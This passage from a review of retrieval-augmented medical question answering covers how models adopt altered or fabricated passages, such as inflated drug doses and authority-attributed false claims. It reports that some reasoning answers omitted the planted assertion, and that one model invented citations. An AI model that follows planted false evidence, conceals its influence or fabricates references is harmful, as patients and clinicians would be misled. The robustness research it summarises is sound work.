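The 920 items also come from only 81 questions. The closed-book test asked each question once and counted the answer for every pair of documents on that question. With 81 independent answers, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 77.5% would be about nine points, compared with three for 920. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a program that always answered "no" would score nearly as well as GPT-4o did without a document.

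Zhang and colleagues define two conditional failure rates, where *N* is a number of items:

over-reliance on memory = *N*(wrong closed-book and wrong with the correct document) / *N*(wrong closed-book)

vulnerability to misleading context = *N*(right closed-book and wrong with the incorrect document) / *N*(right closed-book)

| Model | Over-reliance on memory | Vulnerability to misleading context |
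|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Meditron3-8B | 38.3% | 31.9% |

They conclude that models fail more often by clinging to memory than by following a misleading document. That is true of the rates but not of the number of errors. Meditron3-8B was wrong closed-book on about 162 items and stayed wrong on 62 of them. It was right on about 758, and the incorrect documents misled it on about 242. (A separate count of switched answers in the same paper implies slightly lower vulnerability, about 29% for Meditron and 52% for Llama.)

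"Over-reliance" may also be the wrong term for Llama's errors. With the correct document in the prompt, Llama changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.3% of all items, and relying too much on memory cannot explain those changes. It more likely had trouble understanding long web pages, and both models did best on the shortest ones.

Meditron3-8B was better than Llama at both using correct documents and resisting incorrect ones, so the two abilities don't always trade off. But medical training doesn't reliably improve both. Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, a medically trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, used correct documents better than the original but scored 13 points lower with incorrect ones.

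### Altered drug doses

In *ClashEval*, the best-known earlier experiment on false passages, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including 249 about drug doses from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. They then changed the answer in the source text by varying amounts. For doses, they multiplied the true number by ten different factors from 0.1 to 10.

One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory and 30 mg with the correct passage. When the passage was altered to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Across the test, models followed a passage less often the further its value was from the answer they gave from memory. Plausible errors are therefore the most likely to reach the answer, and a hurried clinician might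 also miss a dose that is 50% too high.

Wu and colleagues use "context bias" for a model's tendency to adopt a wrong answer from a passage when its own memory is correct, and "prior bias" for its tendency to keep a wrong answer from memory when the passage is correct. The table shows how often six models of the time adopted the passage's answer when either the model's memory or the passage was wrong.

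| Model | Followed the passage when only memory was right | Followed the passage when only the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct passages equally often, but GPT-4o followed wrong ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. The paper also gives GPT-4o a context bias of 30.4%, which is half of 60.8% because the denominator there includes both kinds of conflict. Models were also less likely to adopt the passage's answer when their closed-book answer had a higher probability. A rise of ten percentage points in that probability lowered the chance of adopting the passage's answer by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

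Adding four similar documents to each prompt made GPT-4o less likely to adopt the value given in the evidence, whether that value was wrong or right. It adopted the wrong value 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%, and the right value 86.8% of the time instead of 90.3%.

### Newer models and wrong documents

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested three reasoning models on 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. They followed the options with one sentence that either gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or simply asserted that it was correct. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option.

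| Model | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The strongest model was misled least often, but a bare assertion still led it to the wrong option about half the time. These rates cover all questions, including those a model would have got wrong anyway. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 47% to 20% with fabricated evidence and to 13% with the assertion.

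GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often when an assertion was attributed to an authority, 53 points more often when it had no stated source, and only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. If the same holds for retrieved text, a false passage that looks like a guideline would do far more damage than one from a patient forum. Users would often not notice, because on a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's visible answers left out the assertion 87% of the time and the fabricated evidence 52% of the time.

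Recent models adopt false answers more often on simple facts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 general-knowledge questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. On the 279 questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly closed-book, it adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time even when the prompt repeated its earlier answer.

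Following a false passage is weaker evidence that a model is easily misled than it seems, because a prompt that states who directed a film and then asks who directed it reads like a comprehension exercise, where answering from the text is natural. When GPT-5.5 answered in one turn of a conversation and then received a new source that disagreed, it switched its answer 84.0% of the time. The rate was 94.6% for obscure facts and 71.0% for well-known ones, which fits the idea that firmer answers are harder to overturn.

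Small models rarely recover from a wrong answer planted in the passage. The three tested in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* gave 2,350 answers to questions with such passages. They repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time, gave a different wrong answer 36.2% of the time and gave the correct one from memory 4.3% of the time. These figures include questions whose answers the models may never have known.

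### The price of scepticism

Instructions can make some models much more resistant to false passages. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time. The test included only false documents, and the same instruction would presumably make models discard correct passages too, which would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

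Wang and colleagues tested a more balanced instruction, which told models to answer only from passages that apply to the question and otherwise to decline. When the models saw only a misapplied passage, wrong answers that the passage supported fell from 29.3% to 15.1%. But the models declined 77.9% of the questions, and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, even though the models could answer all of these questions from memory. When they saw only the gold passage, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

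A prompt can also ask the model to compare the passage's answer with its own. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash work out the answer the passage implied, give its own answer, compare the two, identify the disputed claim and then decide. They tested this on 2,250 general-knowledge questions, each with an original passage and a version that a language model had altered.

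| Prompt | Original passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval prompt | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Five-step comparison | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The comparison prompt raised accuracy by 15.1 points on altered passages and lowered it by 17.7 on original ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy only when more than 54% of passages are altered (17.7 / (17.7 + 15.1)). Few medical corpora are that unreliable, so the prompt would lower accuracy in most real systems. The gains on altered passages were smaller for three Claude models, between 2.2 and 4.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the alterations, which may have made its own results unusual.

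In a follow-up test, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer with and without the passage. They ranked each answer's probability against the model's usual probabilities for answers of that type and kept the higher-ranked answer. By their averages, the rate at which GPT-4o adopted a wrong passage over a correct memory fell from 61% to about 21%, while the rate at which it kept a wrong memory despite a correct passage rose from 4% to 17%. By these figures, the method improves accuracy when memory is the correct source in at least a quarter of the conflicts. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

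## Tracing required facts from retrieval to the final answer

The experiments with planted passages measured how models respond to text that researchers chose. In an ordinary system, a search engine chooses the text, and some facts the answer needs may never reach the prompt. In a Yale-led study, Kim and colleagues had doctors and medical students trace each required fact from the search results to the citations and then to the final answer. The latest version of the study, from December 2026, also tests two repairs on nine models, including GPT-5.4.

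### 200 questions and 1,924 required facts

Half of the 200 questions came from patients writing to doctors on an online consultation platform, and half were in the style of the US licensing exam. Each question had a reference answer or explanation by a human expert. For the patient questions, the source dataset already marked the statements that a complete answer must contain. For the exam questions, GPT-4o split the expert's explanation into single statements and picked out the essential ones. Together, the two sets contained 1,924 "must-have statements", nearly ten per question. Some of the exam statements may not be strictly essential, because an explanation written for students often covers more than the answer needs.

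The retriever, MedCPT, searched about 24 million PubMed articles, 30 million Wikipedia passages and just over a million passages from textbooks, guidelines and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. It returned 16 passages per question. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B then answered every question both with and without the passages, for a total of 800 answers. The models were always instructed to give references and were allowed to cite outside sources as well as the passages.

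Eighteen annotators made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students and graduates compared each passage with each required fact for its question, about 31,000 pairs, and marked whether the passage supported the fact fully, partly or not at all. They also traced each reference in an answer back to the passage it came from, if there was one. Nine doctors in specialist training judged whether the statements in each answer were true and whether the answer included each required fact.

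The doctors' agreement on factuality was weak, at 0.512 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This matters most for the share of answers that are fully factual, because one statement marked false fails the whole answer. If annotators wrongly rejected 4% of true statements, about a third of ten-statement answers with no false statements would fail. Such mistakes should affect answers with and without retrieval about equally, so they favour neither but make any difference between the two harder to detect.

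### What the search returned

Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages supported a required fact, or about 3.5 passages per question. The search found no such passage for 31% of the questions, so the remaining questions averaged about five each.

The passages covered 40.7% of the required facts, so even a model that used them perfectly would have had to supply the rest from memory. Coverage was lower for exam questions than for patient questions. In the first version of the study, from November 2025, coverage was 33% overall and 26% for exam questions.

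MedCPT ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so it can miss evidence that a doctor needs but that doesn't resemble the question, such as the finding that separates two diagnoses. It can also retrieve passages that resemble the question but are irrelevant. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned passages on Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and on a 1992 film of the same name. Wikipedia supplied more than half of the collection, which probably explains why it included these passages.

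### What the models cited

Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant (41% to 43% in the first version). Picking at random from the 16 passages would give about 22%, so the models could tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones to some extent.

The table follows 100 required facts through the first two stages.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts | 100 | 100 |
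| Supported by a retrieved passage | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Supported by a passage the model cited | 30.6 | 22.1 |

GPT-4o cited evidence for three quarters of the facts that the search had covered, and Llama for just over half. Of every 100 required facts, the search missed 59.3, far more than the models then left uncited (10.1 for GPT-4o and 18.6 for Llama).

The two models also made different citation errors. GPT-4o took about 90% of its references from the retrieved passages but cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant ones per answer, compared with 1.6 for Llama. Llama took 37.8% of its references from outside the passages, and annotators could not verify that 77.2% of those existed. Nearly 30% of all its references were therefore unverifiable, and many had invented titles or authors.

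### Less factual and less complete answers

GPT-4o's answers were fully factual 68% of the time without retrieval and 62% of the time with it. That is a net loss of 12 answers out of 200, which would be distinguishable from chance only if about 30 or fewer answers changed status in either direction. Some answers would have changed even without retrieval, because Kim and colleagues ran both models with some randomness in their choice of words.

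Completeness, the share of required facts that appear in the answer, fell by up to 5.3 points. Kim and colleagues grouped the required facts by what had happened to the evidence and compared each group with the same model's answers to the same questions without retrieval. The group figures below come from the first version.

- **Retrieved and cited:** completeness held up best for these facts.
- **Retrieved but not cited:** completeness fell by 1% to 5%, although the evidence was in the prompt.
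- **Not retrieved:** completeness fell by more than 6% for Llama. The model often left out facts that it had included when it answered from memory.

The last group suggests that passages on other topics can lead a model to omit facts it already knows. Readers would have trouble noticing the omission, since an answer that leaves out a contraindication can still be coherent and correct in everything it mentions.

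Llama's statements were also factual more than 8% less often when they cited an irrelevant passage than when they cited a relevant one. In one case, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg but had not examined which dose was safe. In another, working from memory, GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal, but called it abnormal after a search returned text that gave 25 as the upper limit in a context that did not match the question.

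Retrieval could also change how the models interpreted a question. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models, without passages, correctly described the length of the illness. With passages on past epidemics in the prompt, they described the length of the flu season.

### Which of these differences retrieval caused

The overall comparison is an experiment because the same models answered the same questions with and without passages. If the drop in factuality is larger than chance would explain, retrieval caused it. The breakdowns by citation are weaker evidence because they group facts and statements based on the model's own answer.

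When a fact's evidence was retrieved but not cited, the citation may be missing because the model left the fact out and had no sentence to attach the passage to. In an invented example, a model includes a certain kind of fact in 60% of its answers whether or not it has passages. The uncited facts will be mostly ones it happened to leave out, so perhaps only 40% of them appear in the answers with retrieval, while 60% still appear in the answers without it. The comparison would show a loss of 20 points even though retrieval had no effect.

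Facts with no retrieved evidence do not have this problem, because the search determines which facts those are before the model writes anything. Llama's loss of more than 6% is therefore better evidence that irrelevant passages keep the model from using facts it remembers.

For factuality, the pattern could come from a third factor, the obscurity of the question. An obscure question may have few relevant passages and may also be one the model knows little about, so bad citations and false statements would occur together even if the passages did no harm. Citing a passage also does not prove that the model used it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a citation counts as faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. A model that knows an answer can write it first and then find a document that agrees, which is called post-rationalisation. *Attributable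 Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reproduces an earlier test that exposes such citations, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that in medicine they could lead readers to trust incorrect information.

Individual cases can be more convincing evidence than the averages that a model used the retrieved passages. Llama's answer about a rash described a comic-book character from those passages, which it is unlikely to have brought up on its own. The ibuprofen case is less clear, because 400 mg is a common dose that GPT-4o could have remembered. A direct test would be to replace the cited passage, ask the question again and check whether the statement changed.

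### Rewriting the question before the search

The first repair addresses missing evidence. Sohn, Park and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rationale-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* that some medical questions bury the diagnostic clues in a long patient history, while others are too short to make clear what information is needed. In their remedy, which Kim and colleagues adopted, the model first answers the question step by step from memory. The system then searches with only this draft reasoning, called the rationale, because the question and rationale together are often too long for the retriever.

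HyDE, which searches with a hypothetical passage, works on the same principle. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) compares model-written search texts with the gold evidence to investigate how much such methods depend on what the model already knows.

In the first version of the Yale study, rewriting the MedQA queries raised the share of passages that an automatic filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%, with 256 passages per question. Better passages did not guarantee better answers. Sohn and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on three exam sets, with and without a single passage per question. It averaged 60.2% from memory, 57.5% with a passage found using the original question and 60.1% with one found using the rationale, so rewriting the query only recovered the accuracy lost to retrieval. Their full system reached 66.3%. It also filtered the passages and drew equally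 on four collections, so that PubMed did not crowd out the smaller sets of textbooks and guidelines.

A wrong draft misdirects the search, as when the mistaken guess of parvovirus B19 kept the evidence for ehrlichiosis out of the results.

A search based on the draft tends to return passages that agree with it, which may also explain part of the repair's success. If the draft is right, supporting passages make the model less likely to abandon a correct answer, so accuracy could rise even when the search adds no fact that the model lacked.

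### Filtering the passages

The second repair removes irrelevant passages before the reader sees them. Sohn and colleagues trained a small filter on how passages affected the model. A passage counted as helpful if the model answered correctly only with it. Where the passage made no difference to correctness, they looked at whether it made the model more confident, using perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

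If a model gives every token of its rationale a probability of 0.5, perplexity is 2. If a passage raises those probabilities to 0.8, perplexity falls to 1.25. Sohn and colleagues required the drop in perplexity to be among the largest 25%, because greater confidence does not always mean greater accuracy. A persuasive false passage could also lower perplexity.

Kim and colleagues trained their filter, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, on the annotators' relevance judgements for 3,200 question-passage pairs. The filter answers "Yes" or "No" for each passage. In the table, precision is the share of kept passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that are kept.

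| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 69.7% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 59.2% | 65.7% |

An average question has 16 passages, of which 3.5 are relevant. The trained filter would keep about 2.3 of the relevant passages and 1.6 of the others, so the reader model would receive far fewer distractors but lose a third of the useful evidence. Untrained GPT-4o would keep a cleaner set of passages but discard two thirds of the relevant ones.

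The filter also shares a weakness with the rewritten query. Its input is only the question and the passage, so to classify a paragraph on chlamydia as relevant to the man back from Cancun, it must already link his case to chlamydia.

### Nine models on exam questions

Kim and colleagues tested the system with both repairs, which they call enhanced RAG, on 2,374 questions, up to 500 from each of MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and the medical parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The scores are averages over the five sets, and the table orders the models by their score without retrieval.

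| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Both repairs | Repaired minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | +6.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% | +3.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% | +1.5 |
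| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the scores of six of the nine models. The repairs improved on ordinary retrieval for all nine, but the two most knowledgeable models still did slightly better with no passages. GPT-5.4's remaining shortfall is small enough to be chance (95% interval −2.3 to +0.3), and so is GPT-4o's gain of half a point. The 2.6 points that GPT-5.4 lost with ordinary retrieval are too large a drop to attribute to chance.

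The averages cover five sets with very different results. With ordinary retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.2 points on MedMCQA and lost 3.6 on MedQA. Rewriting the query helped more than filtering. For Llama 3.1 8B, filtering alone added 3.9 points to the closed-book average, rewriting alone added 4.8, and the two together added 6.6. For the 70B model, rewriting alone added 2.4 points and the combination added 2.6, so filtering added almost nothing once the query was rewritten.

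The advantage over ordinary retrieval held for both Llama models at every number of passages from 1 to 64. It varied more with the collection searched. On the harder clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, accuracy fell when the search covered only Wikipedia or only the medical reference works.

### Published cases from JAMA

The 1,278 *JAMA* Clinical Challenges are difficult published cases with answer options, drawn from eight specialties. Kim and colleagues tested four models on them.

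| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 points, so it gave about a third more wrong answers than it did from memory. The repairs recovered all but 1.0 point of that loss. GPT-5.4 appears to be past the break-even point on these cases because it gives so few wrong answers from memory that retrieval has little to correct. The models may also have learned much of what published cases test, as Kim and colleagues suggest. If so, the result is weak evidence about how retrieval would affect answers that depend on guidelines or hospital protocols written after training.

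Experts then repeated the stage-by-stage evaluation on a small sample of these cases with Llama 3.1 8B. They judged the evidence in 27 cases and the answers in 45.

| Measure | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages in the top eight | – | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| Required facts covered by the top eight | – | 33.6% | 41.1% |
| Cases with no relevant passage in the top eight | – | 5 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
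| Cited passages that were relevant | – | 49.0% | 63.7% |
| Statements that were factual | 88.8% | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| Required facts in the answer | 42.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| Correct final answers | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.1% |

The repairs improved the evidence on average but did not reduce the number of complete misses, which is consistent with a wrong draft misdirecting the search. More than a third of the cited passages were still irrelevant, and the answers still omitted more than half of the required facts. The differences in answer quality between the two retrieval systems could all be due to chance, since even the 6.7-point gain in accuracy amounts to only three cases.

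### Dermatology records

The last test used 2,019 past dermatology consultations from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models read the clinical notes and ranked possible diagnoses, with no answer options to eliminate. Hit@1 is the share of patients whose first listed diagnosis matched one in the record.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.2% from memory, 52.4% with ordinary retrieval and 54.7% with both repairs. Most of the gain came from ordinary retrieval, which had not improved the model's score on the *JAMA* cases. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 58.7% to 64.0% with the repairs. Ordinary retrieval changed none of its scores by more than 1.5 points.

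Matching a record is a narrow test, because a reasonable diagnosis may differ from the one the doctor wrote down. Two dermatology residents therefore rated the lists for 40 patients without knowing which system had produced them, and a senior dermatologist settled their disagreements. The residents agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa was 0.50 on one criterion and 0.45 on the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

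At least one of the top three diagnoses was clinically appropriate for 72.5% of the patients without retrieval, 75.0% with ordinary retrieval and 85.0% with the repairs. The gap between the two retrieval systems is four patients, which could be due to chance. All three approaches missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 patients.

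## When retrieval beats memory and when it does not

In the Yale tests, retrieval helped weak models more than strong ones. Across other medical studies, its effect on accuracy ranges from a 38-point gain to a 7-point loss, and model strength explains only part of that range. The effect also depends on how specialised the questions are, whether the corpus contains the answers, and whether the model picks an option or writes its own answer.

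### MIRAGE and MedRAG

In the best-known comparison, from early 2024, Xiong, Jin and colleagues used their MedRAG toolkit to test 41 combinations of corpora, retrievers and language models on their MIRAGE benchmark. In the main test, six models answered questions with and without 32 passages from a mixture of PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia, textbooks and StatPearls, reasoning step by step in both cases.

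Xiong, Jin and colleagues report relative gains of up to 18%. GPT-3.5's average rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, which is 10.9 points, or 18% of its starting score. In the table, the exam sets are MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, and the literature sets are PubMedQA\* and BioASQ.

| Model | Average from memory | Average with retrieval | Change on exam sets | Change on literature sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
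| GPT-4 | 73.4% | 80.0% | −2.2 points | +19.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 71.6% | +2.3 | +23.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.4% | 69.5% | −0.7 | +21.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.2% | 53.4% | −1.8 | +10.5 |
| Meditron 70B | 57.0% | 60.2% | +1.4 | +5.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 52.4% | 52.9% | +0.1 | +1.2 |

All six models scored higher on average with retrieval, but almost entirely because of the literature questions. GPT-4 did worse with retrieval on all three exam sets. PubMed contains the research behind the literature questions, and the search ranked the right abstract first for 79.6% of the PubMedQA\* questions, so retrieval came close to supplying a gold document on this part of the test.

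The three models that gained least from retrieval also had the shortest prompt limits. The passages averaged 221 tokens, so 32 of them take up about 7,100. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mixtral accept at least 16,000 tokens, but Llama 2 and Meditron accept about 4,100 and PMC-LLaMA about 2,000, so their prompts could not have held everything the search returned.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues then kept GPT-3.5 as the reader, used the same retrieval method and changed the corpus. On the BioASQ questions, GPT-3.5 scored 74.3% from memory, 88.5% with PubMed and 60.7% with textbooks. On the medical parts of MMLU, it did better with textbooks (75.8%) than with PubMed (73.4%) or from memory (72.9%).

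The best number of passages also depended on the questions. On PubMedQA\*, one abstract was enough for high accuracy, and adding more lowered it. On the exam sets, accuracy generally rose with more passages, up to 32. Eight or fewer gave GPT-3.5 too little useful information and could interfere with its memorized knowledge.

An earlier study also found that the choice of corpus matters. Wang, Ma and Chen (2023), in *Augmenting Black-box LLMs with Medical Textbooks for Clinical Question Answering*, improved GPT-3.5's results on three exam sets by 11.4% to 13.2% with a collection of 51 textbooks. The collection had about one eightieth as many tokens as Wikipedia but gave results 9.7% to 12.2% better. Not all of the improvement over GPT-3.5 came from the textbooks, because the system also answered each question once per passage and combined the answers in a weighted vote, which can raise accuracy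 by itself.

### What a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 means

A 2025 meta-analysis of studies comparing models with and without retrieval on clinical tasks found that retrieval multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.35 on average (95% interval 1.19 to 1.53). Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) cite this pooled odds ratio in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*.

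An odds ratio of 1.35 adds seven percentage points to the accuracy of a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, but only about two to that of a model that answers 90% correctly. The first model's odds rise from 1.5 (60/40) to 2.03, which gives an accuracy of 2.03 / 3.03, or 67%. The ends of the interval would give 64% and 70%. The second model's odds rise from 9 to 12.2, which gives 92%.

The interval describes uncertainty about the average, so a new system's result can easily fall outside it. Within MIRAGE alone, GPT-4's odds ratio was 2.3 on BioASQ but 0.86 on MedMCQA, where retrieval lowered accuracy. A pooled figure also depends on which studies get published, and studies in which retrieval helped are probably easier to publish than those in which it did not.

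### Small changes and losses in five open models

In their main benchmark, from June 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found much less benefit from retrieval. They tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of questions, using four retrieval methods and four corpora. Two corpora were for experts (PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks), and two came from the public (Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic, a site where doctors reply to patients). Each model received five passages.

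Seven of the ten sets ask for a written answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored these mainly with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Retrieval raised the average score over the seven sets by at most 1.2 points out of 100. The exception was again BioASQ with PubMed as the corpus, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 21.7 to 27.4 and Llama 3.1 70B from 21.9 to 29.0.

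ROUGE-L is a crude measure of medical quality because it scores overlap in wording, and "stop the drug today" and "do not stop the drug today" share most of their words. A one-point change is therefore weak evidence that the answers became more or less correct.

The other three sets, MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, are the multiple-choice exams. The table gives average accuracy on them for each corpus.

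| Model | From memory | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 80.5% | 79.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 83.6% | 86.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 84.6% |

Retrieval lowered the average in 18 of the 20 combinations. The three small models lost between 1.9 and 7.1 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that the two large models stayed within one or two points of their closed-book scores, but Llama 3.1 70B lost 4.1 points with HealthCareMagic and 2.8 with textbooks.

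The closed-book scores look too high. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA and 83.8% on MedQA, more than 20 points above what Zhang and colleagues, who built HealthContradict, report for the same model. In MIRAGE, GPT-4 scored only 69.9% on MedMCQA, and a model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to beat it by 11 points. The cause is unclear, but it could be contamination, the prompt or the way the program extracted the answers.

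The differences between columns are more reliable than the scores themselves, because each row uses the same model and questions. But the differences may still be biased against retrieval if something inflated the closed-book scores.

The comparison between corpora is also doubtful. On MedQA, Llama 3.1 70B scored 91.7% with Yahoo Answers and 81.1% with the medical textbooks. A gap of more than ten points on 1,273 questions is too large to be chance, and it is hard to see why public forum posts would help a model more than textbooks would on a licensing exam.

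Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models' weak use of evidence, not the quality of the search. The main benchmark can't establish this, because it doesn't measure whether the five retrieved passages contained the answers. Five passages may also be too few for exam questions, as the MIRAGE results suggest. In a separate test that varied the number of passages, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 70B did best on multiple-choice questions when given 25 or more passages, although Mistral 7B fell to 51.2%.

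### Consumer health questions

Retrieval also did badly on questions from the public. *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* (Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on a US government health institute's questions about diabetes, digestive disease and kidney disease. The models consistently scored higher without retrieval on word-overlap measures and ratings of quality. With retrieval, they were competitive only in a few areas, such as agreement with scientific consensus and avoiding harm.

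The search had a Precision@5 of 0.15, so on average fewer than one of the five retrieved passages was relevant. The search may have been poor, or the corpus may have held little relevant text. If the corpus held only one relevant passage per question, Precision@5 could not exceed 0.20, and a score of 0.15 would mean that the search found that passage for three questions in four. In either case, the reader had to pick out the useful text from a prompt that was mostly distractors.

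Retrieval also adds little on such questions because they come from public web pages that answer them directly, and models have probably read many similar pages during pretraining.

### Board exams in cardiology and anaesthesiology

Retrieval gave much better results on specialist exams. Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, tested 14 models on 449 questions that US cardiologists use to prepare for certification. The models retrieved from a corpus of 123 guideline and textbook documents. All 14 scored higher with retrieval, and the gain was statistically significant for nine. The table gives the odds ratios for seven of the models, which can be compared with the pooled figure of 1.35.

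| Model | From memory | With retrieval | Change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | +1.2 points | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | +4.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | +9.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | +4.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | +23.6 | 2.8 |
| Cohere Command | 32.3% | 50.6% | +18.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | +32.6 | 4.1 |

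Retrieval helped the weakest models most, but closed-book accuracy didn't fully determine the gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less accurate than GPT-4o closed-book but more accurate with retrieval. Each model wrote its own search queries, so some of the difference may come from better queries rather than better reading of the results.

Llama's gain of 32.6 points with retrieval overstates how much the information in the passages helped. Without passages, the model tended to answer "A" whatever the question and scored 24.9%, about what random guessing would score with four options. Retrieval ended this tendency, so some of the gain came from the model starting to consider the options, which a better prompt might also have achieved.

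Two features of the test favoured retrieval. The corpus matched the exam closely, because certification questions draw on the guidelines that Tarabanis and colleagues collected. The questions are also behind a paywall, and when Tarabanis and colleagues searched the web for the opening words of each one, the results suggested that the questions were not freely available online. The models were therefore less likely to remember the answers than on MedQA, which has been public since 2020.

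Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, found a smaller effect. They took 350 questions from a review book and searched *Miller's Anesthesia*, a standard textbook. Llama 3 8B scored 50.3% from memory and 56.6% with the best of 36 combinations of embedding model, number of passages and randomness setting. After correction for the number of comparisons, most of the 36 scores were not distinguishable from the closed-book score. Letting the model discard passages it judged irrelevant did no better, gaining 2.3 to 4.9 points.

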